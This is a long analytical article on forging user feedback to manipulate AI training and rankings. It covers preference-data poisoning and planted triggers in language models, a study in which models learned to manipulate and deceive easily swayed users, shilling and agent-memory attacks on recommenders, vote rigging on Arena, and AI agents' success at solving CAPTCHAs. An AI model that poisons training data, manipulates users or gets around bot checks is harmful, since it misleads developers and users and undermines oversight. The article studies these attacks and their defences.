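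Multiple-choice answers are also easier to change than open-ended ones. Suppose training raises the probability of a false sentence from one in a million to one in a thousand, while a true alternative stays at one in ten thousand. The model would then pick the false sentence whenever those were the two options, but would write it in only one open-ended answer in a thousand, because it could write many other things. Hillel and colleagues suggest that introducing a new concept is harder than strengthening a habit the model already has, which would explain why insecure code carried over to open-ended answers and wags did not.

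In multiple-choice tests, the forged feedback had far less effect under DPO. With the same 200 forged examples out of 2,000, the false statement about wags reached 11%, compared with 65% under KTO. (The wording leaves it unclear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase over the untrained model.) In open-ended answers, the statement reached 5%, which is more than under KTO with the same amount of data. Hillel and colleagues call the DPO effects "comparable" to those under KTO and conclude that the vulnerability doesn't depend on the method, but their multiple-choice results don't support this.

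A different experiment suggests a reason for the weak results. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes models trained with DPO on preference pairs, 10% of them poisoned to encourage negative opinions about AI. The models learned to give the poisoned pairs' chosen answers a higher probability than the rejected ones, but only partly adopted the negative opinions in their own answers. DPO's loss falls as the chosen answer's log-probability rises relative to the rejected one's, which can happen even when both answers become rarer. Suppose the poisoned data prefers a false answer to a true one. If the false answer's probability falls from 1% to 0.5% and the true one's falls from 50% to 5%, the difference in log-probability shifts by 1.6 in the false answer's favor, and the loss goes down.

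It is also unclear how closely the experiment followed its own rules. The attack requires the model to write every answer the user rates, but the appendix to *LLM Hypnosis* describes a script that builds the training examples from prepared statements and attaches the ratings automatically. The team seems to have simulated a log of ratings and used the elicitation rates as evidence that a user could produce a real one. This difference probably matters little for models that follow the instruction exactly, but more for Zephyr, which often added its own text.

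Both 7-billion-parameter models are small by current standards. The GPT-5 test showed that a stronger model will produce the false answer, but not that training would make the answer persist. The researchers did not filter the ratings, although a company might well notice hundreds of similar prompts asking for a random choice. They also left out other parts of a commercial system that could weaken the attack, such as competing rewards for helpfulness and safety. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate.

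They describe the changes as lasting, but they don't report training the model further on honest feedback. In a related setting, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour. If the forged feedback stops, a company that updates its model every few hours or weeks might gradually undo the changes.

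### Does the number or the share matter?

Hillel and colleagues conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of forged examples rather than their share of the data. In the financial news tests, when the share fell from 10% to 1% but the number only halved, from 200 to 100, false answers dropped from 81% to 73%. If they are right, having millions of honest users gives large companies little protection.

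The proposed explanation is that forged examples all push the model in the same direction, while honest feedback on other subjects pushes it in unrelated directions and cancels very little. That seems right for wags, since nobody else asks about them. It is less convincing for subjects that honest users do ask about. If a fraction c of the m honest ratings concern the same claim and push back equally hard, the net effect of n forged ratings is proportional to

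n − c × m.

If 1% of 10,000 honest ratings concern the claim, those 100 ratings can cancel out 100 forged ones. The ordinary examples in the experiment came from a general-purpose dataset, which probably contained few questions about the false headlines. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how forged ratings would work for a claim that many users would contradict.

The strongest evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data comes from outside preference tuning. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and added documents to the training text that taught the models to write gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but 250 were enough for it to work on every model, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as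 the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. But in both cases the attacker wrote the poisoned text and tied the behaviour to a trigger that ordinary text would hardly ever contain. The honest data therefore did not contradict the attack, and c was effectively zero. Souly and colleagues did not test preference tuning, and they point out that earlier studies of attacks on it never varied the mixture of clean and poisoned data. The 5% threshold for universal jailbreak backdoors can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters, because changing the share within one dataset also changes the number.

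Newer results conflict on whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, found that an AI agent never learned a hidden behaviour from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that the share mattered more for instilling a hidden fondness for Catholicism, as 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 were as effective as 4,000 out of 10,000.

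Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can even strengthen an attack. They trained models to name birds, using outdated 19th-century names whenever the user was called Michael. After training on 600 of these Michael examples alone, Qwen3-8B wrote like someone from the 19th century in 8% of its answers to Michael on other subjects. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users got current bird names raised the rate to 72% for Michael, while it stayed low for everyone else.

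The likely reason is that the old-fashioned examples alone leave it ambiguous whether the style belongs to questions about birds or to Michael. The clean examples show bird questions without the old style, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model that predicts how much of the planted behaviour the trained model will show when the trigger appears:

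L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)]

L runs from 0 (none of the behaviour) to 1 (all of it). There are n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean prompts resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c (not the c used above) describe how strongly the starting model resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. The team uses a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration.

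With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. With only 100 poisoned examples, L can't rise above 0.06 however much clean data the developer adds. In this model, a minimum number of poisoned examples is necessary but not sufficient, and the kind of clean data matters as much as the amount.

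These experiments trained small models to imitate text, which isn't the same as learning from ratings. Even so, they are a good reason not to treat a large amount of honest feedback as a defence. If honest users don't mention the forged subject, the number of forged examples probably predicts their effect better than their share of all feedback does. The share of feedback on that subject that is forged should matter more when honest users contradict the forged claim.

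### The same 1,000 hearts in three totals

The share itself depends on what one divides by. At the rate in Meta's live traffic, the 100,000 conversations with a heart in the Love reward model's training set correspond to about 100 million messages from the chatbot. Suppose 1,000 of those hearts are forged:

| Compared with | Total | Forged share |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | about 100 million | 0.001% |
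| The whole training set | 1 million | 0.1% |
| Positive examples in the training set | 100,000 | 1% |

One in 100 of the examples used to teach the reward model what people love would be false, even though the company could truthfully describe this attack as one message in 100,000.

These percentages measure how much forged material the model trains on, not whether the attack succeeds. There are ten times as many forged hearts as there were false news examples (100 among 10,000 ordinary ones), but their share of the training set is only a tenth as large. The hearts should therefore have more effect than the false news did if the outcome depends on the number of poisoned examples, and less if it depends on their share. Nobody has tested this on a system like Meta's, which combines several reward models.

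The effect would probably also depend on which messages received the forged hearts. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* explains that some of the messages people loved were factual answers that looked correct, but the reward model mainly learned tone. Forged hearts for a certain tone would therefore reinforce something the model already learns easily. A false claim might be harder to teach, although 1,000 hearts on the same claim form a much simpler pattern than factual accuracy in general.

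Sampling can also make an attack depend on the share of feedback that is forged rather than the number. If Meta had drawn its 100,000 hearts at random from a log of a million, an attacker would have needed to forge about 10,000 to get 1,000 into the training set. When a company keeps the size of its training set fixed, more honest use reduces the number of forged examples the model sees. It doesn't reduce that number if the company trains on every rating it receives.

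### Changes that only some users see

Feedback from a minority of users can also change how a model treats them without changing how it treats everyone else. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate and gave high ratings when the model manipulated them. The models learned to recognise and manipulate these users, even when they made up only 2% of the total, while behaving normally with the others. The experiment did not include anyone forging feedback.

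Such targeting is partly a handicap for a forger, because a model that learns to associate a false claim with the forger's peculiar prompts may never repeat it to anyone else. This could be one reason the wag did not appear in open-ended answers, since the request for a random choice, like the name Michael, was a feature that the ordinary examples lacked. Hillel and colleagues did not test this explanation. They could test it by asking the trained model about wags with and without the request, and by checking whether more ordinary feedback widens the difference between the two sets of answers.

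Targeting becomes more dangerous when the forged conversations resemble those of a real group of users, such as beginners asking for help with code. The model could then change its behaviour towards that group while its average scores stayed almost the same. OpenAI's release tests missed sycophancy in GPT-4o even though the change affected users in general. A change confined to 2% of users would be much harder to find.

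## How forged votes and clicks change rankings and recommendations

A forged rating changes what a chatbot writes only if its effect lasts through a good deal of training. Online shops, video sites and public leaderboards use clicks, likes and votes more directly, to decide what goes at the top of a list.

### How fake profiles promote an item

A recommender system predicts what a person will like from what that person and others have liked before. A common method, collaborative filtering, requires no knowledge of the items themselves. If many people who liked one film also liked another, the software treats the two as similar and recommends each to people who liked the other. One simple measure is

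similarity(A, B) = (people who liked both) / √(people who liked A × people who liked B).

Suppose a tiny service has five users. Ann and Ben like films A and B, Cara likes A and C, Dev likes only A, and Eve likes only X. The service recommends to Dev the film most similar to A, which is B. An attacker who wants to promote X then creates profiles that like both A and X:

| Fake profiles | Similarity of B to A | Similarity of C to A | Similarity of X to A |
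|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

Three fake profiles put X at the top of Dev's list, although no real person has liked both A and X. Each profile needs only two likes, one to resemble an ordinary fan of A and one to promote X. Researchers call this a shilling attack.

Three fake profiles are a lot for a service with five users, but the number needed doesn't depend on the size of the service. If X has no real likes, it overtakes B once the number of fake profiles exceeds

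(people who liked both A and B)² / (people who liked B).

If 1,000 people liked B and 200 of them also liked A, the threshold is 40 fake profiles, even on a service with a hundred million users. This measure favours items with few likes, so a service could raise the threshold by treating a small number of likes as weak evidence.

### Recommenders built on language-model agents

Some experimental recommenders use language models instead of a similarity formula. Each user and each item has a memory written in plain language, and a language model rewrites both after the user interacts with the item. Later recommendations depend on the new text. In *Virus Cascade*, Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether false evidence could spread through these memories.

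In one simulation, a claim was planted in the memory of one simulated user, who was removed after a single round while 100 ordinary simulated users continued. By the fifth round, traces of the claim had reached the memories of 38% of them, compared with a background rate of 2%. Some of the users it reached had no items in common with the first user.

An outsider can't write into a user's memory, so the main attack used only actions available to a merchant. It rewrote the target product's description to mention qualities that people value in popular products, and it added five fake users to the 100 ordinary ones. Each fake user interacted with at most six items, starting with popular products and ending with the target. In simulations of three recommenders, each with two sets of Amazon data, the product reached the top 20 for an average of 38.4% of users, compared with an average of 19.9%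 for the best earlier attack in each setting.

Hao and colleagues don't report how often the product appeared before the attack, so the change in exposure is unknown. Each list ranked 100 items, so a random order would put the product in the top 20 for 20% of users and in the top ten for 10%. After the attack, the product appeared in the top 20 nearly twice as often as it would by chance, but its average for the top ten was only about 12%. The targets were obscure products that might do worse than chance without the attack, so the real gain could be larger.

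The attack needed both the new description and the fake users. On one recommender using CD and vinyl data, the full attack put the product in the top 20 for 37% of users. The figure was 13% with the new description and random fake interactions, and 7% with the old description and the planned interactions. Human reviewers would probably not catch the new descriptions, since 20 judges flagged 21.9% of them as manipulated, compared with 19.3% of the originals. The effect weakened when the researchers kept the number of fake users at five and raised the number of ordinary users to 500.

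In *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 users and gave the attacker control of a quarter of the user agents and a quarter of the item agents. They measured how far planted ideas spread through the other agents' memories, not how often anyone saw a product. The ideas spread to more of the item agents when the same users shared a smaller catalogue.

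### The Like Trap

In *The Like Trap* (2026), Xing, He and Li study an attack on an AI agent that manages one person's social media account. The attack targets the agent rather than the platform's recommender, and it uses no fake users or fake likes. The attacker publishes some posts, the agent likes a few of them, and those likes lead the recommender to show the agent more of the attacker's posts.

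The simulated recommender gives each post the score

score = (similarity to the user's profile) × (1 + average similarity to the last five liked posts).

Suppose an ordinary post has a similarity of 0.80 to the profile and 0.60 to the recent likes, which gives it a score of 0.80 × 1.60, or 1.28. A planted post with a similarity of 0.70 to the profile would normally rank lower. But if the agent has just liked five very similar planted posts, so that the post's similarity to the recent likes is 0.95, it scores 0.70 × 1.95, or about 1.37, and ranks above the ordinary post.

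Xing and colleagues generated 200 posts for each user and added them to a pool of 2,000 ordinary posts. They wrote the posts in five stages, the first close to the user's interests and each later stage further away. They ran the simulation for 50 user profiles with six language models. In each of 400 rounds, the agent saw ten posts drawn at random from the 100 highest-scoring posts. Posts from the last stage first filled half the feed after an average of 179 to 247 rounds, depending on the model.

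Some of this may be an effect of the simulation, which removed each post from the pool once the agent had liked it, so the ordinary posts that best matched the profile gradually ran out. But the likes also contributed, because the later stages took over the feed sooner when the researchers gave past likes more weight. The earlier stages helped too, but weren't always necessary. With only the last stage in the pool, 40 of the 50 users still saw at least one of its posts.

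The agent chose to like the posts, so this isn't spoofing, and its account would pass a check for fake accounts.

### How votes become scores on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard for AI models. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before the site reveals their names. The scores come from the same Bradley-Terry formula that Meta used for ad texts, on a different scale. If one model leads another by d points, its chance of winning a vote between them is

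P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The software computes the scores that best fit all the votes so far. A model with a ten-point lead over another would beat it only 51.4% of the time, so models of nearly equal quality can hold different ranks. Suppose a model has won half of its 20,000 votes against opponents of equal strength. Another 700 wins would raise its share to 51.7% and its score by about 12 points.

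Someone who wants to add those 700 wins must know which answers the model wrote, but the site hides the names until after the vote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) reports a test of how well this protects the ranking. The researchers collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers to recognise each model from the words it used. With the most revealing kinds of prompt, the classifiers were more than 95% accurate for most models.

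The team then simulated an attack using 1.7 million past votes. The attacker voted for or against the target whenever the classifier spotted it, and otherwise didn't vote. An interaction is any prompt that the attacker submits, with or without a vote:

| Change in rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
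| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The model that rose from second to first was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with about 20,000 real votes. The attack took 45,000 interactions because the site picks the two models in each match at random. With 129 models, any particular one appears in about 1.6% of matches (2/129), which gives the attacker about 700 chances to vote.

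The count of 696 votes seems to leave out the classifier's mistakes. At the 5% false-alarm rate assumed in the simulation, the attacker would wrongly identify the target in at least 2,200 of the other 44,300 matches. The resulting votes would go to many different models and largely cancel out, but the attacker would cast more votes and be easier to notice.

### Voting on other models' matches

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that false votes can raise a target model's ranking even in matches where the target doesn't appear. The software fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can change the target's score. Suppose the target has won half of its many matches against model B. False votes for B against other models raise B's score, and the target's record against B then implies a higher score for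 the target too. An attacker can also vote against the model ranked just above the target.

When Min and colleagues added 20,000 false votes to about 1.5 million real ones, the target model rose about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in the target's own matches. The target still gained at least five places when it never appeared in a match. The attacker in these tests knew the name of every model. In a smaller simulation with 25 models, where a classifier had to identify them, the average gain was three to five places.

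Min and colleagues write in their abstract that "hundreds" of false votes can improve a model's rank. Their attack used 20,000 votes to gain ten places, an average of 2,000 votes per place, so hundreds would be enough only for the easiest moves. They also count every match as a vote, so their 20,000 should be compared with the 45,000 interactions in the earlier study, not its 696 votes. The two attacks still differ in difficulty, because the targets in Min and colleagues' main tests started at around 90th place. Huang and colleagues found that models near the bottom needed only about 30% as many votes to climb a few places as models near the top.

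### Arena's defences and what they cost an attacker

Huang and colleagues told Arena about the problem in August 2024 and worked with it on defences. Arena already had bot protection, limits on how often people could use the site, checks for malicious users, and a filter that discards votes when an answer reveals the model's name. When the study came out, Arena was adding a login and CAPTCHAs, tests meant to stop automated programs.

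The study estimates the price of an attack as

cost = accounts × price per account + actions × cost per action + cost of the classifier.

With no defences, an attacker needs only one account, and the classifier, at about $440, makes up nearly all of the cost. Limiting the number of actions per account adds little to the cost if accounts are cheap. If Arena allowed 100 actions per account, 45,000 interactions would require 450 accounts, which would cost $45 at ten cents each.

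Rejecting repeated prompts would help more, if the estimate is right. Huang and colleagues put the extra cost at about $2.20 per action, because the attacker would have to train a new classifier for each prompt. The total is $99,000 if every interaction needs a new prompt, but about $1,500 if only the 696 votes do. Both totals could be too high, because an attacker might not need a new classifier for each prompt. The second study's classifier identified which of 25 models had written an answer 79% of the time, even on prompts it had not seen in training.

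Both teams also tested checks for unusual voting. A statistical comparison with ordinary users caught attackers who voted at random in matches without the target, but not those who followed the public ranking in those matches. Huang and colleagues suggest showing each user a slightly altered ranking, so that anyone who copies it stands out. Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the published ranking less accurate.

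Min and colleagues tried discarding any vote for a model whose past results implied less than a 30% chance of winning, but the target model still gained six or seven places. A rule like this also discards honest votes when a weaker model gives the better answer.

### What has happened since

Neither team cast false votes on the live site, and Arena said in the first study that it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. Arena's statement is weak evidence that nobody had tried, because a careful attacker would be hard to spot. An anonymous person has since claimed to have rigged the ranking and profited from bets on it. Nobody appears to have confirmed this claim, and Arena responded that its protections filter such votes.

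Attackers could profit from forged votes by betting on the rankings. A listing on Struct describes a prediction market in which 12,396 traders bet a total of $6 million on which company would have the top Arena score at noon on 31 December 2025. To win such a bet, an attacker would have to keep a model in first place only until the score was checked.

Model providers can also rise in the rankings without false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a review of two million matches, found that Arena had let a few providers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. The highest score reflects luck as well as quality. If ten equally good versions each have a score with a standard error of 5 points, the best one will look about 8 points better than it is, on average. Arena replied that this bias disappears quickly and said it would state explicitly that all providers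 may test several versions.

Arena has become much more valuable since the two rigging studies. In October 2026 it raised $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). It has added an alignment ranking, which covers problems such as models taking actions the user didn't ask for and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Arena also sells companies detailed analyses of their models based on visitors' feedback, so forged votes could mislead developers as well as the public.

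### False "not spam" reports to Gmail

Google has described real attacks on a classifier that learns from its users. A Google spokesperson told the Daily Dot that Gmail's spam filter uses machine learning "powered by user feedback". When users mark a message in the spam folder as "not spam", they give the filter an example of mail to let through. Spammers can do the same for their own messages from accounts they control.

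In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Elie Bursztein of Google reported that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly sent false reports on a massive scale to mislead a spam filter. Bursztein counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The article doesn't say how many false reports the groups sent or whether the filter got worse, so it is good evidence that people attack feedback channels but not that they succeed.

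Spammers have two advantages over someone who forges ratings for a chatbot. They earn money from every message that gets through and leads to a sale, and they can send mail to their own inbox to see whether the attack is working.

Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, so that a small group can't supply a large share of the data. He also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from fake feedback is responsible for it. Google had seen attackers buy fake engagement for other people's content, either to hide their own activity or to get innocent users punished. If a shop removed every product with fake likes, a seller could get rid of a competitor's product by buying likes for it.

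### Why rankings move more easily than a chatbot's answers

Every vote that passes a leaderboard's filters counts directly toward the scores. A forged rating of a chatbot's answer works only if it changes the chatbot's answers to new questions, which the forged ratings about wags mostly failed to do.

A ranking also makes small differences visible. The 12 points in the earlier example change a model's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to 51.7%. Nobody reading the model's answers would notice the change, but it could be enough to put the model in first place. Recommenders have similar thresholds, since a product that moves from 21st to 20th place may go from the second page to the first. By contrast, if forged feedback made a chatbot 1.7 percentage points more likely to repeat a false claim, most people who asked would get the same answer as before.

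Rankings are easier to repair, however. If Arena finds 696 false votes, it can delete them and recalculate the scores. Recommenders with agent memories may be harder to clean up, because the planted claim in Hao and colleagues' test kept spreading after they removed the user who introduced it.

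## Checks that feedback comes from a real person and device

Arena can delete false votes only if it finds them. A company could instead try to keep false reactions out by checking people or devices before their reactions count. It can check that an account belongs to a distinct person, that a living person is in front of the sensor, that the device and its software are unmodified, or that nobody altered the recording after capture. Passing one check is little evidence for the other three claims, because an unmodified phone may have nobody holding it and one living person can run a hundred accounts.

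### Logins, phone codes and CAPTCHAs

A login is the weakest check that accounts belong to distinct people. It shows only that several reactions came from the same account, but that allows the company to limit how many it counts from each one. The limit matters for stronger checks too, because an attacker can spread the price of passing a check over all the reactions from an account:

cost per counted reaction = (price of passing the check / reactions counted per account) + cost of producing the reaction.

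A phone verification costs an average of $0.26 in the US. This adds about a quarter of a cent to the cost of each fake reaction if the company counts 100 reactions from each account, and 26 cents if it counts only one.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) for services that verify people's identities. The *Guidelines* require phone codes to have at least six digits and expire within ten minutes. A correct code confirms only that the user can receive messages at that number, and SIM farms sell that access. NIST also recommends checking how long a phone subscription has existed. That would make new SIM cards less useful to a forger, but it would also count against honest people who have just changed their number.

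A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) says the premise is to make automated registration expensive, not impossible. AI systems have quickly become better at these puzzles. In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* tested people and AI agents on 20 types of puzzle. People solved 93.3%, and every agent did much worse. In December 2025, *AgentBay* reported that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 still failed 36% of its attempts.

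By June 2026, the best AI agent could solve most ordinary CAPTCHAs. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA, such as typing distorted text, dragging a slider and clicking icons in order. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 90% of the time on a clean page, 79% on a page with distracting content, and 62% on harder versions of five of the puzzles.

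The agents did much worse when software also recorded their clicks and drags and rejected correct answers if the record didn't fit the way the puzzle is meant to be solved. On the eight kinds of puzzle with this check, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 24%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 45%, down from 71%. Checking the process therefore seems more promising than drawing harder pictures. However, Song and colleagues wrote their own rules and did not reproduce the full bot detection of a real service. An attacker could also probably train software to satisfy a fixed set of rules.

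Newer models still fail some simple puzzles. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a Claude model too powerful for Anthropic to release widely that had to pick the shape that didn't match the others. It went over the same images for so long that the puzzle expired. This is a single transcript, so it doesn't show how often the model fails. Rijo, by contrast, writes that software now passes CAPTCHAs faster than people do. Both could be right, because software built only to solve CAPTCHAs, unlike a general agent, doesn't have to work out how to use the page.

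A high failure rate also doesn't stop a forger who can try again. If each attempt succeeds 45% of the time, independently of the others, the forger needs an average of 2.2 attempts per pass and gets through within three attempts 83% of the time. Locking people out after one failure would also block some honest people, who failed about one puzzle in 15 in *Open CaptchaWorld*.

### Identity documents and personhood credentials

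An identity check starts with a photograph of a document, such as a driving licence. Software looks for signs of forgery and compares the portrait with a live picture of the applicant. The service can then compare the applicant's face with every face on file to stop the same person registering twice.

Under NIST's limits, the document software may accept at most 10% of fraudulent documents and reject at most 10% of genuine ones, and the face comparison may fail to match at most 1% of genuine applicants. If the errors are independent, a service that only just met these limits would turn away about 11% of honest applicants on the first attempt (1 − 0.90 × 0.99).

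Commercial checks of identity documents can perform poorly. The US Department of Homeland Security tested seven of them in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), using real documents from Maryland and California and fraudulent ones made with the help of a government laboratory. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, five of the seven accepted more fraudulent documents than the department's threshold allowed. One rejected over 97% of the genuine documents but accepted more than 10% of the fraudulent ones.

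When a service searches for duplicate faces, NIST allows one false match per 1,000 searches. At that rate, a company that enrolled 100 million people would wrongly flag 100,000 of them as duplicates. NIST requires a human to review each case before the service turns the person away.

A personhood credential is meant to show that someone is a real person without revealing who they are. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, argue for such tools as a response to AI systems that can pass for people online. In a typical design, an issuer such as a government office checks once that the applicant is a person who doesn't already have a credential from it. The applicant's phone creates a secret key k, and the issuer certifies it without seeing it. When the person visits a website, the phone calculates

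pseudonym = F(k, name of the website),

where F is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that convinces the website that the pseudonym comes from a certified key without revealing which one. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on one site, so a chatbot company could count each person once. On another site the pseudonym is different, so the two companies can't use it to link their records.

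The credential limits each person to one account per issuer. If a company accepts credentials from three issuers, someone who qualifies for all of them can have three accounts. People can also lend or sell their credentials, and the cryptography can't verify who is using one. NIST's list of threats to identity checks includes attackers who trick real people into completing the process for them, for instance by posing as a potential employer.

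### Liveness detection and its two error rates

Liveness detection tests whether a biometric signal comes from a living person present at the sensor. Passive systems examine ordinary pictures for signs of a fake, such as the edge of a mask or the glare of a screen. Active systems prompt the person to blink or turn their head, for example, and check the response.

Either kind of check can wrongly accept an attack or wrongly reject a genuine user. The system scores how suspicious each picture is, and the operator sets the threshold for rejection. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also rejects more genuine users, so one error rate is not very informative without the other.

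In the largest independent test, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, ran 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine pictures or videos at NIST. They tested the detection of impersonation, where the attacker wants to pass for a particular person, separately from evasion, where the attacker wants to avoid being recognised. Creating a second account under another name counts as evasion, so evasion is closer to what a feedback forger would do. The table shows the share of attacks that the best algorithm missed when it was set to reject 1% of genuine pictures:

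| Attack | Missed as impersonation | Missed as evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen | 0% | 0.9% |
| Printed photo or screen, close up | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |

Ngan and colleagues described only the attacks that several developers' algorithms detected well. The best algorithm varied from attack to attack, so no single product did this well on all of them. Combining the scores of four good algorithms beat the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation attack and most types of evasion.

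These results may not carry over to a feedback channel. Everyone in the pictures had a neutral expression, but the channel would have to handle smiles and frowns. The test also used stored images and did not cover active systems or injected video.

RIVR tested 18 newer liveness detection products, six active and 12 passive. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of the passive systems met the threshold for stopping attacks. It accepted 1.7% of attacks, rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. One active system accepted 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds. Another active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users.

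A company would also have to decide how often to run the check. If it checks people only when they register, someone can pass once and then let software run the account. If it checks them before every reaction, the errors and delays add up. With a 4.8% rejection rate and independent errors, an honest user would have a 39% chance of failing at least one of ten checks, and ten checks at 23 seconds each would take nearly four minutes. An active check would also interrupt the reaction the company wanted to observe. A fast passive check is therefore the only realistic choice for spontaneous expressions, although just one of the 12 passive systems in RIVR stopped enough attacks.

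### What the standards cover

The international standard for testing liveness detection, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines the two error rates and how to measure them for presentation attacks, such as masks and replayed videos. Separate standards cover injection attacks. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta of CLR Labs says these standards matter because the best liveness systems easily recognise a fake face on a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera.

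In October 2024, the European standards body CEN provisionally approved CEN/TS 18099, the first specification for testing injection attack detection, for an initial three years (CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024)). The 2026 edition, published in Sweden as SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), requires laboratories to also test whether a system accepts legitimate users. It excludes presentation attacks and the security of cryptographic hardware, so a product can pass without showing that it can detect a mask or protect its keys. An international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, uses the European specification as its starting point (Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*) and had reached a first working draft by April 2025 (ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025)).

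NIST's SP 800-63-4 guidelines address both kinds of attack. A service that collects biometrics remotely must accept fewer than 7% of impersonation attempts in tests that follow ISO/IEC 30107-3. It must also look for virtual cameras, emulated devices and jailbroken phones (those with the manufacturer's restrictions removed), and analyse the media for signs of forgery. NIST warns that liveness detection makes injection harder but can't deal with every case. The guidelines apply to services that verify people's identities, so a chatbot company that only wanted to know whether a smile was real would have to choose its own limits.

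### Device attestation

Attestation is a cryptographic statement by a device about its own hardware or software. Typically, the manufacturer puts a private key into a protected chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the device connects, the company's server sends it a fresh random number. The device calculates a hash (a short fingerprint) of the software it is running, and the chip signs the hash together with the random number. The server then checks the certificate and signature, and compares the hash with those of approved software. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old statement.

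NIST recommends attestation for remote identity checks but doesn't require it. Attestation would be especially useful where a device sends the company only expression features, because it could show that approved software calculated them.

It could also make Sybil accounts much more expensive. Suppose a suitable phone costs $100 and the company allows three accounts per phone. Each account then requires about $33 of hardware, over 100 times the price of an American phone verification. However, the forger could resell the phones afterwards. The company would also need to recognise each phone to enforce the limit, which is a form of tracking.

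An attacker who owns the phone still controls what is in front of its camera, so an approved app on an unmodified phone will process footage of a screen, a mask or an actor. The owner also has unlimited time to look for flaws in the approved software. Many people use chatbots in a web browser on a computer, where this kind of attestation is often unavailable. A company that required it would lose feedback from these users, but exempting browsers would let forgers easily submit fake feedback through them.

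### Signed capture

A signature can also protect the recording. The best-known system comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that publishes a standard for recording the history of digital media. C2PA (2025) describes the system as opt-in. The camera takes a picture and records statements about it, such as the time and the camera model, which C2PA calls assertions. It then hashes the picture, combines the hash with references to the assertions, and signs the result with its private key. Anyone who receives the picture can calculate the hash again, and it won't match the signed one if even one pixel has changed.

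A valid C2PA signature is good evidence that nobody has altered a recording since the camera signed it, provided that the camera signs only what it should. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) found that the Z6 III could combine several pictures, including one from a camera without C2PA, into a photo that passed the authentication checks. Even a camera working as intended can sign a photo of a screen showing a deepfake, as SoftwareSeni's *How C2PA Content Credentials Work and What Their Limits Are* points out.

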